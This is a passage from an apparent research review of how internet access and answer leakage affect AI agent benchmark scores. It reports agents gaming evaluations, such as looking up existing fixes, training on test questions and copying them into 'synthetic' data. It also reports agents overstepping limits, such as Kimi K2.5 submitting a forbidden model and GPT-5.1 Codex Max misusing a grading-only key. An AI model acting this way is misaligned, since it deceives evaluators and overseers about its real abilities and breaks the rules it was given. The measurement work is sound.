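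A leak may not change the score if the agent already has the answer. In one BrowseComp run, the agent used independent sources to find the years an author had worked as a probation officer. It then searched for the exact wording of the question and found a dataset with the same answer. Other agents got both the search steps and the answer from published transcripts in which an earlier agent had solved the question.

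Pang and colleagues developed a competing agent, Glasseeker-9B, and report no leakage rate for it, so their comparison isn't neutral. They also tested models without search, and GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions.

### Why the rates differ so much

Estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, measured how often agents try to cheat. They gave nine agents 20 SWE-bench Pro tasks each, with git history and GitHub available, and told them that the task was a work test for a job interview. A judging model counted a task if the agent deliberately looked for the existing fix, even if it didn't find it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this on 68% of tasks, Kimi K3 on 53% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on 50%. Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 15% down to 5%, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6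 Sol never did it.

These rates can't be read as inflation, because a failed search adds nothing to the score and a successful one may reveal a fix that the agent could have written. With only 20 tasks, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The definitions behind the main figures are far apart:

| Source and test | What counts | How often | Fall in score after closing the leak |
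|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Retrieved the known fix and passed | 63% of successes | 14.1 points, including any access gain |
| Gupta and colleagues, Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro | Displayed the exact fix in git history and passed | 4.7% of tasks | 6.9 points |
| Pang and colleagues, five agents on BrowseComp | Reached benchmark material that matched the question | 2.1% to 11.2% of runs | 0.1 to 5.1 points |
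| Han and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | Had a copy of the benchmark among its sources | 3.4% of questions | About 0.5 points (estimate) |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Passed by reading newer code | 0.1% of logs | Not measured |
| Phan and colleagues, 20 SWE-bench Pro tasks | Looked for the fix, even if it failed | 0% to 68% of tasks | Not measured |

Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between Cursor's and CAISI's results, because both counted successes that used the known fix, and Cursor found hundreds of times as many. The models also differed. CAISI's logs came from models released in 2025 or earlier, and only two of those models succeeded by finding solutions online. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models do this far more often, which fits the increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

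The trend has not continued in every family. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Its successor, Opus 5.5, made no attempt in the 20 CheatBench tasks. An agent has to look for the answer as well as be able to find it, and a stronger model is not necessarily more likely to look. Developers may have trained the newer models not to look for answers, but the studies also used different prompts and harnesses.

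The gap also tends to grow with effort, though less regularly. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap for Opus 4.8 was between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings and rose to 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. GPT-5.5's gap grew from 1.1 points at medium effort to 3.4 at extra-high. A model that works longer has more chances to find the fix, and on a hard task it may start looking for it after its own attempts fail. Opus 4.7 was an exception, with a slightly smaller gap at its highest setting than at the one below.

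The clearest experimental evidence shows that inflation depends on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to inspect the git history before editing any file. Under its normal prompt, Qwen3.5 27B scored 47.4% with later commits available and 47.7% without them. With the new instruction and the commits available, it scored 55.5%. Under those same conditions, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% under its normal prompt without the commits. An evaluator might write such an instruction in good faith, since reading the history is sound practice on a real project.

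Prompts can also discourage leakage. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the coding tasks, Muse Spark's leakage rate fell from 50% to 35% and Fable 5.1's from 10% to zero, while Gemini's stayed at 5%. These drops amount to a few tasks, so they are only suggestive. The rate also varied with the harness. Kimi K3's was 53% in its developer's own harness and 68% in a general-purpose one.

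Prompts may also explain an apparent conflict over Opus 4.6. It lost 6.9 points in Gupta and colleagues' tests, which removed only the later commits, but less than one point in Cursor's, which removed the entire history and most web access. Gupta and colleagues' harness encourages models to use tools heavily, and Jain noticed that attempts to find answers increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Both results could be right if Gupta and colleagues' harness led Opus 4.6 to explore more of the history. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is correct, a model's leakage rate in one harness can't be carried over to another.

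The age of a task probably affects this inflation in two opposing ways. Solutions accumulate after a problem becomes public, as the project releases a corrected version, competitors post walkthroughs, and other people copy the benchmark. This would explain why Han and colleagues' agents did worse when they could see only pages older than the test. But an older answer is more likely to be in a model's training data, so the agent has less need to look it up. None of these studies varied the age of a task while holding everything else constant, so the size of either effect is unknown.

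## What happens when agents do machine-learning research with the internet on?

An agent asked to improve a language model can find shortcuts on the internet, such as the test questions or a model that somebody else has already improved. These shortcuts exist even though the task is more open-ended than fixing a bug from an old project or answering an exam question, which both have published solutions. Many methods could work, and no web page contains the complete solution.

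PostTrainBench, the fine-tuning test described earlier, is the best-documented case. Rank and colleagues pair four small base models, which have learned only to continue text, with seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 tasks. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Agents have ten hours and open internet access for each task.

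The prompt forbids training on the benchmark's test data, changing the evaluation script, and fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied. It doesn't forbid looking at the test questions. The agent can also run the evaluation script at any time, so the test that decides its final score also guides its work.

### Scores in March 2026 and since

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

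1 / (official score − base score)

The base score is the base models' score before any further training, and the official score is the same models' score after post-training by their own makers. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, the official score is 85.0% and the base score is 1.5%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the official score is 29.2% and the base score is 1.7%. Closing the whole gap on either benchmark adds about 6.2 points to the overall score, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

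In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%. The differences among these three agents are within the variation between runs. More than a third of Opus 4.6's improvement over the base models came from BFCL, the benchmark with the mislabelled test data.

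Much of this early progress is less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail by giving their answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training. The researchers expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models format and instruction-following. An agent could write many of the examples for that itself, so internet access may matter less at this level than at higher scores, where they expect agents to need harder methods, such as learning from a stronger model.

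Scores have risen since March. The PostTrainBench team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system of several cooperating agents, all running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in an ordinary harness. *TrainExplorer*'s system beat the official models on BFCL, 92.0% to 85.0%, but scored only 11.4% on AIME. Stronger models have come out since, so 39% is unlikely to be the limit.

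Tests of the *TrainExplorer* system also hint that access to research literature helps. Before training, a planning agent consults a library built from more than 300 papers and picks methods that suit the task. Without the planning stage, the score on one base model fell from 37.8% to 32.5%. This test removed the library and the planning together, so the loss of the papers may account for only part of the drop.

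### What the judge caught

An AI judge inspects the code from each run. If it finds that the agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model, the run receives the base model's score. In the March study, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs.

Eight of those 12 flags were for HumanEval, the programming benchmark, and none involved SmolLM3, one of the four base models. Opus 4.6 attempted HumanEval three times with each base model, so it made nine attempts with the other three models. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the agent cheated in eight of those nine.

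Rank and colleagues describe four ways that agents trained on test material. The most common was to load the benchmark and train on it directly. MiniMax M2.5 did this with all 448 GPQA science questions, repeating them ten times so the model would memorize them. Agents also copied test questions into their own scripts as "synthetic" examples. In one such script, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged.

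Some agents tailored their training data to the evaluation. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data for those failures, while Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the health benchmark and wrote data to match. Test material also entered indirectly when Opus 4.6 downloaded a public collection of coding exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval. An agent could easily do this without noticing.

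Working backwards from the evaluation is the hardest of these to judge, because studying a model's mistakes is ordinary research practice. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tell agents to diagnose failures and choose training data accordingly when they collect example runs. Researchers usually diagnose failures on a separate set of development questions. PostTrainBench has no such set, so an agent that studies its model's mistakes is studying the test questions. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) has stricter rules, which keep benchmark questions and anything derived from them out of both the training data and the material the agent uses for diagnosis.

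The judge also caught one model substitution. After its attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted the version that Qwen's developers had post-trained, and said so in a note in the code. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused a key to OpenAI's models. The harness supplied the key only for grading, and two and a half hours in, the agent wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with it. At around seven hours, after several failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the restriction had dropped out of the text the model could still see.

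They also argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their own results only weakly support this. Opus 4.6 had the most flags and the highest score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and two of the flagged agents, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, scored only about 10%.

### What the penalty does to the score

Giving a flagged run the base model's score probably understates what the agent could have done without cheating, as does marking the run as a failure. If eight of Opus 4.6's twelve HumanEval runs received base scores, the other four must have averaged roughly 40% to 50% to produce its published mean of 24.7%. If the flagged runs had matched that average without cheating, its overall score would have been about two points higher.

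Cheating that AI judges miss raises an agent's score. One HumanEval run that reached 99% by training on the test would add about 0.8 points to an overall score averaged over three attempts, so even a few missed runs could change the order of the top three agents.

An agent also loses little by being caught cheating, because the penalty is to receive the base model's score. In March, an honest run could score lower than that if training damaged the model. Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the base models averaged 20.4%. An agent caught cheating would have received the higher figure. Under the current scoring, as Gao and colleagues describe it, an honest run can no longer fall below the base score, so a failed attempt and a detected cheat receive the same score. The March prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so it probably had little effect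 on how agents behaved in those runs. It would matter more to a developer who used these scores as a training signal.

OpenAI's shorter version, PostTrainBench-Lite, has 12 tasks of five hours each. It scores each result from 0, for matching the base model, to 1, for matching or beating the official model. A flagged run scores 0, which is equivalent to the full version's penalty. The cap of 1 limits how much undetected cheating can raise a score.

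### Why the task can't simply go offline

Disconnecting the sandbox from the internet would remove part of the task. Post-training depends on good data, and Rank and colleagues deliberately leave agents to find it. Offline, agents would be limited to data the evaluator had chosen, so the score would be a weaker measure of their ability to choose data themselves.

Blocking only the test data is difficult because Hugging Face hosts it alongside the legitimate datasets. Allow-lists often work by domain, and *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) explains that the proxy can identify which site an agent contacts but not which files it fetches, so permitting a site permits everything on it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a filter that can also block particular paths within a site. In its machine-learning tasks, agents can install packages from PyPI and download models, but they can't download datasets from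 Hugging Face. This blocks the most direct route to the test questions, but it also prevents the search for data that PostTrainBench is meant to include.

An evaluator could use such a filter to block only the pages of the seven benchmarks. Copies under other names and derived collections like the one Opus 4.6 used for HumanEval would still be available, so the evaluator would have to keep finding and blocking them.

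Taking the agent offline wouldn't remove the test questions either, because the evaluation script it uses to measure its progress runs the real test. The agent could still copy questions from the evaluation or generate data to fix particular failures. Two of the seven benchmarks also use GPT-5-mini to grade the answers, so the script has to contact OpenAI. An offline version would need a local grader for those two.

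Gao and colleagues tried a compromise on version 1.1. They downloaded datasets in advance, including those other agents had used in published runs, and left the network open. They write that this gives agents enough to work with and helps prevent invalid strategies. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% with this arrangement, close to its official 27.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2%, compared with the 26.9% that *TrainExplorer* lists for the same model with the same ready-made post-training workflows.

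The ready-made data apparently made little difference, though Gao and colleagues also used a less powerful GPU, which may have hidden a gain. Earlier agents had also chosen the datasets, so an agent that starts with them no longer has to discover which ones are worth using.

With open access, an agent can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which it downloads a larger model, has it answer practice questions, and trains the small model on those answers. According to Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its 28 runs, mostly on the health and writing benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. DeepSeek's model also had the highest score of the agents they ran, 36.4%. They warn that distillation may be a fairly simple way to raise a score. It counts as access gain under the definitions used so far, since the rules permit it and practitioners do it too. Still,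 an agent that distils a strong model has shown less inventiveness than one that reaches the same score without that help.

### What happened when researchers removed the rules

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) reran PostTrainBench on HumanEval, first with its original prompt and then without the four rules that restrict what agents may do. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the rules and in four of the five runs without them, in several cases by training on the test set.

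With a two-hour limit and the same base model, agents scored 86.0% and 99.4% in two runs where they cheated, and 5.5% and 4.3% in two where they didn't. An agent that didn't cheat reached 53.0% when given ten hours. Leakage can therefore inflate a single run's score on this benchmark by more than 80 points, far more than the average inflation measured on bug-fixing tests.

If the rules made no difference, a split as uneven as zero of four runs versus four of five would occur about 5% of the time. The runs also differed in base model and time limit, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It also fits poorly with the earlier results, in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly broke the same rules on the same benchmark. Prasad and colleagues may have used a different Claude model or a different standard for cheating. Four clean runs are too few to show that written rules prevent leakage.

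The next test used a gentler instruction, which was to keep a log of experiments. Opus 4.6 ran on GSM8K six times with no rules. Two of the three runs without a log cheated, and none of the three with a log did. Mean accuracy was 79.1% without the log and 70.7% with it. With three runs in each group, the difference in cheating could easily be chance. In the main *BAITBENCH* study, more than half of the runs cheated even though every agent had to keep a log.

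That main study shows that some of these problems have little to do with the internet. Seven agents worked on small prediction tasks using only the files supplied, and the researchers had planted a shortcut in the data. In one task, records from the same users appeared in both the training data and the visible test. An agent could look up a user's typical value instead of learning a rule that would work for new users. Judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Opus 4.6. A warning in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the average by only 6.2 points.

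"Reward hacking" here also covers ordinary optimization that happens to exploit the flaw. Using a user's past values is a normal technique when the same users will appear again, so some of these agents may have misread the goal rather than cheated. The study's most useful feature is a second test that the agents never see. In the task with yes-or-no answers, the runs the judges flagged typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the visible one, while the other runs lost about half a point. PostTrainBench could use the same check if its designers wrote new questions for each benchmark, which would be easier for school mathematics than for graduate-level science.

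### Access rules in other research tests

Older research benchmarks differ mainly in what they give the agent. According to *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents in CORE-Bench receive a study's code and data and must regenerate specified results, while agents in PaperBench must replicate AI papers from scratch. Using the original code is therefore legitimate in CORE-Bench, but would let an agent skip most of the work in PaperBench.

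MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. Competitors often publish their solutions, so an agent could find them online, as with the bug-fixing tests. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning problems. These problems have no single answer to copy, but an agent may still find a good method online.

Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, AUTOMAT, contains 85 claims from papers in computational materials science. The agent receives the claim, the paper and sometimes the original code or data, and must produce evidence for or against the claim. The researchers remove any links in the papers that might lead to released solutions, although they hadn't seen any agent follow one. They also hide from the agent a step-by-step procedure, written by experts, that the grader uses to check the work.

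Most AUTOMAT claims centre on a numerical result, so the agent often knows from the start which number it should get. Because an agent could easily fool a grader that checked only the final number, AUTOMAT's grader also examines the commands, files and reasoning. It found circular reasoning in 22% of Kimi K2.5's runs and in 5% to 9% of runs in the other four set-ups. One agent got almost exactly the published number but had calculated it on the wrong subset of the data.

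The best agent on AUTOMAT, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims. Success rates were between 37% and 71% on claims that came with essential code, models or data, but near zero for most agents when they had to rebuild the procedure from the paper. The two groups contain different claims, so the supplied material doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that what a benchmark's designers put in the task folder can affect scores as much as their network settings do.

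Keeping agents from finding an answer in a published paper can require blocking many web addresses. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents web access for five AI research tasks but blocks 160 addresses, about 32 per task. These include preprints, conference pages, code repositories, authors' websites and 31 mirrors or archived copies. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) assumes that its list of blocked addresses is incomplete. A proxy blocks requests to known sources of answers, and a judging agent then searches the logs for sources missing from the list. The judge has the correct answers, its own internet access and no time limit.

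*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The researchers first allowed internet access so that agents could read about specialized techniques. But the problems reserved for the final test came from a public database, and the researchers found it nearly impossible to stop agents from accidentally bringing in information about them. They then turned off the search tool and told agents not to use the internet, but left the connection on. None of the agents tried to install a package, so the researchers concluded that full isolation would have been better.

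*1GC-7RC* (2026) bans internet access and new packages in seven tasks that last between 40 and 120 minutes. The ban suits these tasks because agents mostly train models from scratch on supplied data. The prompt states the ban, and the researchers check logs and files afterwards and disqualify runs that broke it. If nothing else blocks access, this protects the scores as long as the checks catch every violation.

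*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents full internet access and uses tasks chosen to have no published answer. The tasks are follow-up questions to existing papers, and the papers' authors confirmed that they knew of no published work that answers them. Agents can therefore search the literature as a researcher would.

| Test | Task | Outside access | Where the answer is | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
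| PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues) | Improve a small model | Open internet | Hugging Face and the evaluation script | AI judge, base score for flagged runs |
| *ResearchGym* | Five AI research tasks | Web with blocked addresses | Published papers, code and copies | 160 blocked addresses, AI inspection |
| *Agent in a Bottle* | Build a cheap tool for unlabelled data | Web through a proxy | Public sources, some unknown | Blocked addresses, then a search of the logs |
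| *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* | Work on SAT solvers | None, by instruction | Public database | Search tool turned off |
| *1GC-7RC* | Seven model-training tasks | None, by instruction | Supplied test or validation data | Audit and disqualification |
| AUTOMAT (Huang and colleagues) | Check a scientific claim | Paper, sometimes code and data | Often in the claim itself | Hidden procedure, grading of the whole run |
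| *BAITBENCH* (Prasad and colleagues) | Predict values in a table | Supplied files only, by instruction | Visible test file | Second, hidden test |
| *Into the Unknown* | Unanswered research questions | Open internet | No known publication | Confirmation by the papers' authors |

Unanswered questions come closest to real research, but they are harder to grade because there is no known result to compare with the agent's. Graders for *Into the Unknown* instead mark each submission against a list of criteria. Agents with open internet access can't look up an answer until someone publishes one, but after that the designers will have to block the answer or replace the question.

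## How much do agents lose when they are cut off?

An agent in a closed sandbox loses its access gain, the part of its score that comes from honest use of outside resources. Researchers have estimated parts of this loss by running the same agent with and without one resource, such as web search, documentation or a forum for sharing results. The losses range from nothing measurable to almost the entire score, and the largest come from missing tools rather than missing information.

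### Five agents, one small model

The comparison closest to real research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train bad behaviour out of small language models. In this comparison, the small model was Qwen3.5-2B and the behaviour was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user.

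Before the five agents start, four others search the literature and write a survey of earlier methods. Each of the five then repeats a cycle for up to 48 hours. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard, searches the web, picks a method and writes it up as a short paper. An AI monitor checks the code, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scores the result. The score and the code go on a forum that the whole team can read.

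The evaluator uses several sycophancy benchmarks and calculates, for each one, how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share of headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a benchmark score from 40% to 55%, for example, closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that make the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions don't count.

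Chen and colleagues ran the team under four conditions and compared the best score among the first 150 methods:

| Web search and paper retrieval | Literature survey | Shared forum | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| No | Yes, stored before the run | Yes | 29.4% |

The best result came from a team with no web access. Chen and colleagues write that the forum and the survey appear to matter more than the internet, but they call this finding suggestive because they ran each condition only once. When they repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table.

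The table shows signs of this noise. The estimate that the survey adds nearly nine points comes from comparing the two teams without web access. If the survey added that much and the internet added nothing, the unrestricted team, which had both, should have scored about 29%, but it scored 23.3%. The same unrestricted run later reached 26.4% just by trying more methods. That gain of 3.1 points is larger than the 2.6-point gap between its earlier score and that of the team with neither internet nor survey.

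The scoring rule also magnifies small changes. It takes the geometric mean of three benchmarks, so doubling the share closed on the hardest one, say from 5% to 10%, would by itself raise a score of 23.3% to 29.4%, a 26% increase.

More runs would settle the question. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented figure), an experiment would need about 16 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at roughly $4 per agent per hour, so 32 full-length runs would cost about $31,000, not including GPUs.

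In a single run, a team without live search closed 29.4% of the headroom, which shows that live search isn't necessary for a score of that size on this task. But the team still had outside information, because other agents had already searched the literature for it. None of the four conditions was a closed sandbox, since every team kept web access, the forum, or both.

Searching may also help unusually little on this task. Across the study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach published in 2023. Opus 4.8 had probably learned about that approach in training. An agent could lose more without search if the key paper on its problem came out last month. Testing a bad idea also took only half an hour here. Where each experiment takes a week, reading about other people's failures first should help more.

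*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a counterexample to the forum result, using 14 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Three agents working in parallel without contact earned a medal 52.4% of the time. When they could broadcast messages to one another, the rate fell to 33.3%, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

Most of that fall came from choosing the wrong attempt to submit. If the agents had always submitted their best attempt, the rates would have been 60.7% and 53.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The forum in the sycophancy study displayed scores from a separate evaluator, while the Kaggle agents had only their own estimates to share. The Kaggle agents may therefore have passed mistaken confidence on to one another, but neither study tested this explanation. Sharing also makes runs depend on one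 another, which makes them harder to compare.

### Do agents need to install packages?

In the SAT-solver experiment described earlier, no agent tried to install a new package, which seems to show that agents can manage without them. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* covers 567 runs. In each run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had two hours of working time to write a solver for one family of logical formulas.

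The restricted agents' solvers beat the best of four recent competition winners on 121 of 189 families. The pilot agents with internet access also performed well, but leaks had contaminated their results, so the study has no reliable score for comparison and can't show how much performance the restricted agents lost.

The lack of installations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt told the agents not to use the internet, and an obedient agent might have ruled out installing anything. The researchers had also stocked the image carefully. Agents in the pilots often tried to use missing command-line tools, such as a text-search program and a debugger, so the researchers added them. The final image also contained compilers, Python, two existing SAT solvers for comparison and documentation for the proof formats.

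The task suited isolation in other ways. Each finished solver had to run without outside software, so installing a library would have helped little. The solvers mostly combined known algorithms from a large public literature, which the model had presumably learned in training.

CAISI found the opposite in its own logs, where agents used the internet most often to install packages. Agents on hacking tasks also consulted documentation, "cheat sheets" for programs and languages, and FactorDB. In response, CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. Its hacking tests still allow package installation and access to a few approved sites.

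These findings are compatible if agents mostly install what the image lacks, since a general image for varied hacking puzzles lacks more of what agents need than a well-stocked image for a narrow task. If so, evaluators could avoid much of the loss from blocking package registries by predicting which packages agents will need and including them in the image. Pilot runs and logs of failed requests from a closed sandbox can help with that prediction. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what its agents try to reach.

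How often agents use the internet is a poor measure of how much access raises their scores, though. An agent may install a familiar library when it could easily write the few functions it needs. It may also fail to use the internet when doing so would have helped.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, includes a follow-up experiment for agents that neglect the web. The researchers told two models to look for existing methods and code before writing their own. A control group got the same instruction without web access, so it had to rely on memory and the files already in the sandbox. The control was needed because telling an agent to plan before coding could improve its work even if it never opened a web page.

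### When information is missing

Agents lose the most when they don't already know the missing facts and can't calculate them or find them elsewhere. *ProfBench* (2025) tests models on professional work in fields such as finance and consulting, and normally gives them the source documents for each task. Without those documents, the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini fell by 9.4% to 11.9% overall, and by 17.1% to 18.7% on criteria that involved extracting or recalling information. The models' replies were often requests for the missing figures, such as a property company's income for a particular quarter.

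Web search recovered only 4.1% to 7.0%, even though all the documents were on public websites. So on these tasks, a model given the right documents without search did better than one that had to search for them. Newer models are better at searching and would probably recover more. But web access doesn't guarantee that an agent finds what it needs, and careful preparation can make up for a lack of access.

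Documentation seems to matter less when the agent can read the code it describes. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that short descriptions of code helped when the code was too long for the model to take in at once, but were redundant when the agent could read the source. Occasionally they did harm, because a full description of a file led the agent to rewrite the whole file instead of making a small repair.

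This suggests that an agent in a closed sandbox loses little by not having documentation if the library's source code is on the disk. The evidence is limited, since the largest test used one inexpensive model and summaries of about 80 words, which are a poor substitute for a manual. It also doesn't apply to a remote service, such as an unfamiliar payment system, where the agent needs the documentation because it can't read the code.

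Search tools can be redundant for the same reason. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They normally have Loogle, a search engine for Lean's main mathematical library. With all their tools, agents solved 36 to 45 of the 72 problems. Removing Loogle alone left the success rate about the same, because the agents could still search the library's files on disk.

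### When the environment is broken

When the researchers removed the tools that run Lean code and report errors in the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 4 of the 72 problems and a Gemini model solved only 1. The agents still had the library and their knowledge of mathematics, but they couldn't check whether a proof worked. Removing just one of these tools reduced their success much less, because they could partly substitute another.

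*SimuVerity* (2026) reports a similar drop in engineering. Its agents build models in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and control systems. The researchers chose ten tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 had done well, then stopped it from running simulations but let it keep the tools for building and compiling models. Its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9. Scores on tasks chosen for past success tend to fall somewhat on a second attempt, but that effect is too small to explain a 70-point drop.

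Neither experiment cut off the internet, but both are relevant because closing a sandbox can accidentally disable a tool. A commercial program may need to contact a licence server before it starts, or a build may try to download a component halfway through. The agent then scores low in the closed sandbox, which looks like a large gain from internet access. The loss does reflect a difference from real work, where the agent would have a functioning program, but an evaluator could remove it by repairing the image without opening the sandbox.

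A sensible check is to run a known correct solution in the closed sandbox before testing any agent. This catches tools that fail outright, but it can miss problems with tools that an agent needs only while looking for the solution, such as a debugger. The pilot runs in the SAT study were better for finding those problems.

Missing files can have the same effect as broken tools. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four faulty competitions in MLE-bench, one of which asks for predictions about pairs of atoms in molecules. Kaggle's original competitors received the three-dimensional structure of every molecule, but MLE-bench's preparation script left out the structures for the test set. An agent working from the supplied files therefore had a harder problem than the human competitors whose scores it was compared with.

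The other three faults made the tasks easier by leaving answers in the files. In a competition to find structures in kidney images, for instance, the test folder included the outlines the agent was supposed to predict. Mistakes in what a closed sandbox contains can therefore raise or lower a score. MLE-bench's maintainers know about all four faults but have put off fixing them to avoid invalidating scores already on the leaderboard.

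### Memory and time limits

Even a complete image can fail if the container is too small. Anthropic noticed this when almost 6% of its Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs ended in infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Container software can guarantee a container a certain amount of memory and set a separate limit, which can be higher, at which it kills the container. Anthropic's system had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run.

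Anthropic then tested the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% with no cap, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. At three times the recommended resources, errors had already fallen to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise. Most of the crashed runs would therefore have failed anyway, and the extra successes did not come mainly from preventing crashes.

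Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. The added resources had begun to help agents solve problems by letting them install large libraries or run memory-heavy test suites. SWE-bench was less sensitive, with scores rising 1.54 points when agents had five times the memory, across 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

Resource limits can also change how much internet access helps an agent. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing Python's standard data-science libraries, which crashes the container if it has too little memory. Other models avoid the problem by coding the mathematics themselves. An evaluator who compared open and closed sandboxes under tight memory limits might conclude that package access is useless,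 when the agents lacked the memory to benefit from it.

Isolation probably lowers agents' scores more under a short time limit than under a long one. An agent without a library can often write a substitute, but this takes time that an agent with the library can spend on the task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely or never run out, so they should have time for such workarounds. However, nobody has used it to compare open and closed sandboxes at different time limits.

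These effects are as large as most of the differences in the sycophancy study. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. The same caution applies to a small gap between open and closed scores.

### Tasks that never enter the test

Isolation also affects results by limiting which tasks a benchmark can include. A task that needs a live website is impossible in a closed sandbox, so designers usually drop it. Dropped tasks don't lower an agent's score, and readers can't tell from the score that they were left out.

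*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of selection. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The benchmark blocks internet access because agents that had it often looked up the original source, even when told not to. As a result, it excludes programs that depend on an online service, including a chess program that finds opponents on lichess.org, a tool manager that downloads software from GitHub, and a reader for Wikipedia articles.

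Yang and colleagues kept 18 other networking programs, including web clients, port scanners and tools that look up internet addresses. A computer can send network traffic to itself through an address called loopback, so an agent can start a small server inside the sandbox and test its program against it. The researchers point out that these tasks are difficult because the agent must handle protocols and format output, which doesn't require a distant machine.

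The benchmark therefore still tests network programming, but it leaves out software built around a third-party service, which includes much commercial software. Developers of such software have to handle slow replies, usage limits and formats that change without notice. An agent's success with a local server it wrote itself is weak evidence that it could handle these problems too.

An audit in *cua-speedrun* (2026) excluded 74 of the 369 tasks (20%) in OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. Three people judged whether each task required a live public service, and the audit kept only the 295 tasks that all three agreed to include. The purpose was to keep results comparable over time rather than to prevent leakage, since live websites change, go down or block automated visitors.

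Suppose an agent solves 177 of the 295 remaining tasks, for a reported score of 60%. If the evaluator had kept the other 74, which need a live service, and run all 369 in a closed sandbox, the agent would have failed those 74 and scored 48%. Removing them therefore hides a 12-point loss. The effect on the score of an agent with network access is harder to predict, since the excluded tasks may be easier or harder for it than the rest.

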